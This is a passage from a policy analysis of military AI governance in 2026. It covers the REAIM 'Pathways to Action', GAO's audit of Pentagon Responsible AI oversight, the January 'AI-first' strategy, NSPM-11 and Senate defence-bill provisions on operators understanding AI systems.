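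Requiring "trust" is odd, because on the road where half the flags are wrong, an analyst who understands the recogniser well will check a flag before trusting it. The clause makes more sense if "adequately" also applies to "trust", so that personnel should trust an output as much as the evidence justifies. The Declaration's phrase about automation bias could have expressed that meaning, but the Blueprint does not use it.

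The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) calls for training so that those who operate military AI, and "those in the chain of command", understand its capabilities and limitations. It no longer calls for personnel to explain, trace or trust outputs. The training clause is close to measure G, but it refers to commanders more explicitly and adds a structured period of training and familiarisation before operational use. The document also calls for relevant personnel to take part in developing and testing the systems.

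The *Pathways* treats explainability and traceability mostly as work for institutions. It calls for audit trails and documentation throughout a system's life, ways to report incidents, and research into interpretability. It says better assurance methods can address the challenge of explainability, but warns that AI may advance faster than those methods. This resembles the Declaration, under which users need functional understanding and the organisation needs records. The *Pathways* is more realistic in its demands than the Blueprint, but it gives an analyst less reason to insist on an explanation for a particular flag.

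The *Pathways* also encourages each state to name a national contact within its relevant departments, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Other governments could ask this contact about training and testing, though the text does not require the contact to answer. Britain's senior officers do similar work inside individual defence organisations.

Fewer states supported the 2026 text than the earlier ones. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it. According to RSIS (2026), the number had reached 40 by 26 February, compared with more than 60 for the Blueprint and more than 50 for the 2023 text. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 endorsers, including the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France and Germany.

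The United States had endorsed the Blueprint, but it declined to endorse the *Pathways*, as did China. That decision did not affect US endorsement of the Political Declaration, which is a separate text, or the training rules in Directive 3000.09. However, the United States, which drafted measure G, has not joined the newer commitment to train commanders before they use a system. Of NATO's 32 members, 24 are on Spain's list. The other eight are the United States, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and the three Baltic states. All eight are still committed to NATO's own principle of explainability and traceability.

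## Who checks compliance and what the checks have found

The US Department of Defense has far more detailed rules on understanding AI than NATO does, but officials can still ignore them if nobody checks compliance. The department's "traceable" principle rests on a memorandum, so no court or outside regulator enforces it. The department's own offices, its inspector general and Congress have to catch any breaches. The fullest check so far came from GAO, Congress's audit office, on 14 October 2026.

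### Who could notice a breach

The CDAO leads the department's work on Responsible AI, and GAO describes three CDAO offices that could come across a poorly understood system. The Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for easing policy barriers. The Policy Branch compares particular uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps, risks and safety problems, and the Capabilities and Development Branch plans to gather lessons from across the department. GAO does not say that any of the three can stop a project.

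In August 2025, the CDAO also moved down the hierarchy, from reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary to reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

The services and agencies do most of the Responsible AI work, and each was supposed to appoint or hire someone to lead it. They know the most about their own projects but also have the most reason to overlook faults in them. Under the department's 2023 data and AI strategy, they assess their own maturity levels and proceed accordingly. If the Army bought the truck recogniser, for example, it would judge whether its own commanders knew enough about it.

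The inspector general (DoD OIG) is more independent. Its evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI made two recommendations to the office. Inspectors had already confirmed the correction for one, and the CDAO had at least proposed a remedy for the other. Inspectors could also visit a unit and ask an operator under what conditions the system fails, which would test the "traceable" principle more directly.

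Congress can cut a programme's funding or write a requirement into law. It receives an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons, but for information on most other military AI it depends on hearings, GAO and questions to officials. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon.

If an inspector does find a commander who has never heard of the recogniser's error rates, the inspector can report it, and the commander's superior can order training or take the software away. But the principles set no penalty and no point at which a unit must stop using a system. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, made a similar point to Eisner about the 2021 memorandum that set out the department's six Responsible AI tenets. She said people in the department understood that they should follow it, but "it's a memo,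 right, at the end of the day", not a department instruction.

In a few cases, the department can enforce understanding more firmly. Three senior officials can refuse to approve an autonomous weapon if its operators do not use their training, and a contracting officer can refuse a delivery that lacks the documents the contract requires. Neither power helps with the recogniser if it is not a weapon and its contract does not mention data cards.

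### What GAO found

A Senate committee called for the GAO review in its report on the defence bill for fiscal year 2025, and the review ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and one official answered for each project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a news site about AI, lists the ten parts as the five armed services within the department, the Special Operations and Cyber Commands, and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, imagery and maps, and weapons of mass destruction.

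According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, and GAO's summaries of the projects include information up to March 2026.

| Subject | Result for the ten projects or components |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said they did not match |
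| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The teams in the first row that had found risks knew something about how their systems fail, which is part of functional understanding. The four that had found none may have had safe systems, or they may not have looked for risks. Czyz told Eisner that some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team would not yet know much about how its system behaves in the field.

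The two press accounts give the same number for the second row but differ on what the four officials meant. In Eisner's account, the projects' requirements were not "aligned with Responsible AI tenets". EconoTimes makes the stronger claim that no requirements matched the tenets, which would be false if even three of a project's fifty requirements did. Neither wording shows that the people on those projects failed to understand their systems. The tenets do not mention traceability, and a team could test the truck recogniser thoroughly and brief every analyst without a single requirement that refers to the tenets.

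The third row matters more for understanding. If nobody monitors the recogniser after the unit moves to a road with few military trucks, nobody will learn that half of its flags are now wrong. The officials who did not know were involved in building the projects, so any monitoring plans that existed had not reached people who might have been expected to know about them.

Two respondents' comments bear on the "traceable" principle, which calls for transparent and auditable data sources. The Air Force told Congress's auditors that its industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny. By this account, the Air Force could not get what the principle requires. The Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, so staff there would have to do without the toolkit's worksheets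 and checklists or find a way to bring them in.

### The council and the empty posts

GAO also examined the offices that should have helped the ten projects. The Responsible AI Working Council has been the department's permanent working-level forum on the subject since May 2021. CDAO officials acknowledged that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed competing work, including the toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

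Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work from the department's 2022 implementation plan. The Air Force, which was building its own governance structure, had difficulty finding out what other components did. The council has since met again, but it still has no charter setting out its responsibilities or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the meetings could lapse again.

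A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts for the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by that month, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Three people each working 1,700 hours a year could spend about 13 hours on each reported use if they did nothing else. The Defense Innovation Unit allows a project up to 18 hours just to fill in its worksheets. The division does not have to review every project, because the components do most of the work, but it clearly could not check whether they had done it well. In April 2026, almost four years after the implementation plan was approved, CDAO records listed 29 of its 64 lines of effort as unfinished.

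GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and deal with the division's shortage of staff. The department agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told Eisner that, as of 22 October, the department had done neither, though only eight days had passed.

The department's record on earlier GAO recommendations is mixed. After GAO asked it to review its AI strategy regularly, the CDAO set up an annual process in March 2024, which GAO accepted. The department has been slower to define its AI workforce. In August 2024 it told GAO that it would assign codes to AI work roles by September 2026 and needed more money to finish. By September 2025 it had sent GAO nothing further. If the department cannot identify its AI workforce, it will struggle to identify the "relevant personnel" who need to understand its AI under the "traceable" principle.

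In another review, defence officials told GAO that they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because department policy did not require them to collect any. Those lessons could have included contract terms on data rights and testing. An Air Force buyer who cannot get a vendor to describe its training data might therefore never hear that a Navy buyer has solved the same problem.

### What ten answers can show

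GAO warned that its survey cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Even a random sample of ten projects would give only a rough estimate. If three of ten randomly chosen projects had no known plan for monitoring, a standard calculation would put the share among all 378 projects between about 7% and 65%, or roughly 25 to 247 projects. That range does not apply to GAO's findings because its projects were not a random sample.

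Ten answers are enough to show that three officials working on military AI did not know whether anyone would monitor it, and that one armed service had trouble seeing inside the models it bought. The findings about the council and the division are firmer, since they come from the people who run those bodies and do not depend on the sample.

The answers are also old. GAO published them exactly 14 months after the survey closed. Officials gave them before the January 2026 strategy, so the strategy cannot have caused the mismatch with the tenets, and the survey cannot show what effect the strategy has had since.

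Most importantly, GAO did not test whether operators or commanders knew the limits of a system. It asked officials about risks, requirements and oversight. A direct check would not be hard to design. For each of thirty fielded systems, auditors could use the latest test report to identify the three conditions in which the system fails most often, then ask the commander and two operators to name them, without warning. For the truck recogniser, good answers would include rain and places where military trucks are rare. If a system had no test report, that would be a more serious finding than a commander or operator failing to name the conditions.

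### The January 2026 strategy

A six-page memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026) sets out a strategy for becoming an "AI-first" fighting force. It does not mention the 2020 principles or the tenets. A section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" gives that term a different meaning. The department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and it must use models free from usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity and the head of acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services.

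A language model can be neutral and have no usage restrictions, and still be badly understood. Such a model may invent a detail in every tenth intelligence summary. A vendor may restrict a use because its model performs badly for that purpose, so a buyer who has a restriction removed should still find out why it was there.

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic was about such restrictions. According to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for all lawful purposes and designated the company a supply-chain risk. They disagreed about who decides how the military may use a model, not about whether the military understands it.

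Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to make all existing AI policy guidance consistent with the memorandum. This could change the toolkit, the worksheets and other documents that put the "traceable" principle into practice, even if the principle itself stays the same.

The strategy's Barrier Removal Board could affect individual projects sooner. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering was to set up the board, which would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing, certification and data sharing among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". The 2020 principles are not statutory, and the strategy makes no exception for them, so the board could presumably waive requirements based on them. The CDAO, which promotes the principles, now works under the Under Secretary who oversees the board. The strategy does not require the board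 to publish its waivers, so a commander might receive a system without learning which requirements the board had waived.

Officials pay attention to the figures their superiors ask for, and the strategy requires the CDAO to report how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Those figures wouldn't show whether the people using a system misunderstand it, and heavy use could even be a symptom of automation bias. The strategy also requires documentation for the interfaces between components, so that another company can replace a part without the original contractor's help, but that documentation wouldn't show where the training data came from.

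### NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, put more weight on checking. The White House organised its policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test it rigorously. Because this requirement comes from the president, the department's waiver board presumably cannot exempt a project from it entirely, though the board could still argue about what counts as rigorous testing.

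The list does not include "traceable", "explainable" or "understandable". "Controllable" comes closest, because the memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it where necessary. That requires someone to look at the results, and three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would. "Steerable" refers to shaping a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Developers already do this when they train a model whose workings they cannot explain.

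The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls accountability a "central pillar" of the policy. The passage forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It makes commanders and agency heads answerable for respecting the Constitution and civil liberties, but does not make commanders answerable for knowing how often a recognition system is wrong.

NSPM-11 also repeats the January strategy's emphasis on rapid adoption and orders agencies to update their AI policies and review them every year. It set a deadline of 3 September for a government-wide policy on AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and for a classified annex. Companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy could lose their contracts, but there is no comparable penalty for a unit that uses AI it does not understand. The memorandum states that it gives nobody a right to sue.

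Commentators disagree about how much the memorandum changed. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the testing requirement as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity with the Biden administration than change, at least on paper, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible AI chief at the National Security Agency, considers the standard precise but warns that its value depends on the means to verify it. The privacy group EPIC is more critical, and its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about rights and privacy as lip service.

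Nguyen's warning is the most useful on what the memorandum adds to the understanding clause, because the department already had a principle but lacked people to check compliance with it.

### Whether the 2020 principles still stand

The department has left the 2020 principles in place. Neither the January strategy nor NSPM-11 amends or withdraws them. NSPM-11 rescinds a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, "and associated guidance", but the principles are not guidance associated with that memorandum, because the first Trump administration adopted them before Biden took office. Nine months after the strategy, GAO still defined Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing the principles.

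This is good evidence that nobody has publicly repealed them, but weaker evidence about what happens inside the department, where the CDAO has orders to revise guidance and could do so in documents that outsiders do not see. "Responsible AI" now has two meanings, one based on the 2020 principles and the other on objective models without usage limits. An official choosing between the latest model and one whose data sources he can audit will probably follow the Secretary's recent orders, which come with monthly reports, rather than a six-year-old principle.

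### Whether delay costs more than imperfect AI

Hegseth is willing to accept imperfect AI in return for speed because he regards military AI as a race. In a speech at SpaceX in January, he complained about staffing and committee cycles that take months or years. The harm done by approval delays is easy to miss because nobody counts the people a delayed system would have saved.

Critics reply that careful work can speed adoption. The department's own 2022 plan justified Responsible AI partly on the grounds that people adopt AI sooner when they have reason to trust it. GAO's findings offer some support. When the council stopped meeting, the Air Force had more trouble learning from other components while it built its governance structure, so less coordination did not reduce its work. Nguyen rejects the idea that the only choice is between rapid deployment with few guardrails and no deployment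 at all.

The argument for speed is also weaker against the understanding clause than against long approval procedures. The clause does not require perfect AI, but a commander who accepts an imperfect recogniser because she needs it tomorrow has to know how imperfect it is to weigh the risk that Hegseth wants her to take. If testers already know that it wrongly flags 6% of civilian trucks in rain, telling her takes a few minutes. Measuring that rate may take weeks, and the department can reasonably shorten the work when waiting is very dangerous, but it should then tell her that nobody has measured the rate.

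### What the Senate provisions would require

Congress could give some of these duties a firmer legal basis. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into the main text. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep human authority over lethal force.

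According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that commanders and operators can take ultimate responsibility for the use of force. People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The draft would also ban the use of AI and autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it would not ban their use for choosing nuclear targets.

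Two of the requirements come close to the understanding clause. Systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and "logic" behind the selection of targets. The monitoring data would help the drone operator only if he could interpret it. The record-keeping rule would make a form of traceability a legal requirement, though "logic" is ambiguous for an opaque model. A log might record the camera image, the software version, a score of 0.93 for "tank" and the rule that the drone attacks above 0.90. An investigator could read the whole record without learning why the network gave the image 0.93.

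None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to understand a system. A duty to exercise judgment implies some knowledge, but the draft apparently specifies how much only with the word "appropriate", which has also caused difficulty in the department's principles. The bill would indirectly come closest to creating a legal duty to understand by writing into law the existing weapons review, which includes a check that operators and commanders use their training. This would not cover weapons outside the review.

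The Barrier Removal Board could not waive a statutory requirement under the January strategy. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of NSPM-11 and the revised weapons rules into law to make them a credible commitment. However, Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

In mid-October the bill was still unfinished. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's draft. A week later, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, Allison McManus was still urging lawmakers to include strong safeguards. The two chambers have to agree on one text before it can go to the president, and the bill lapses if it has not become law when this Congress ends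 on 3 January 2027.
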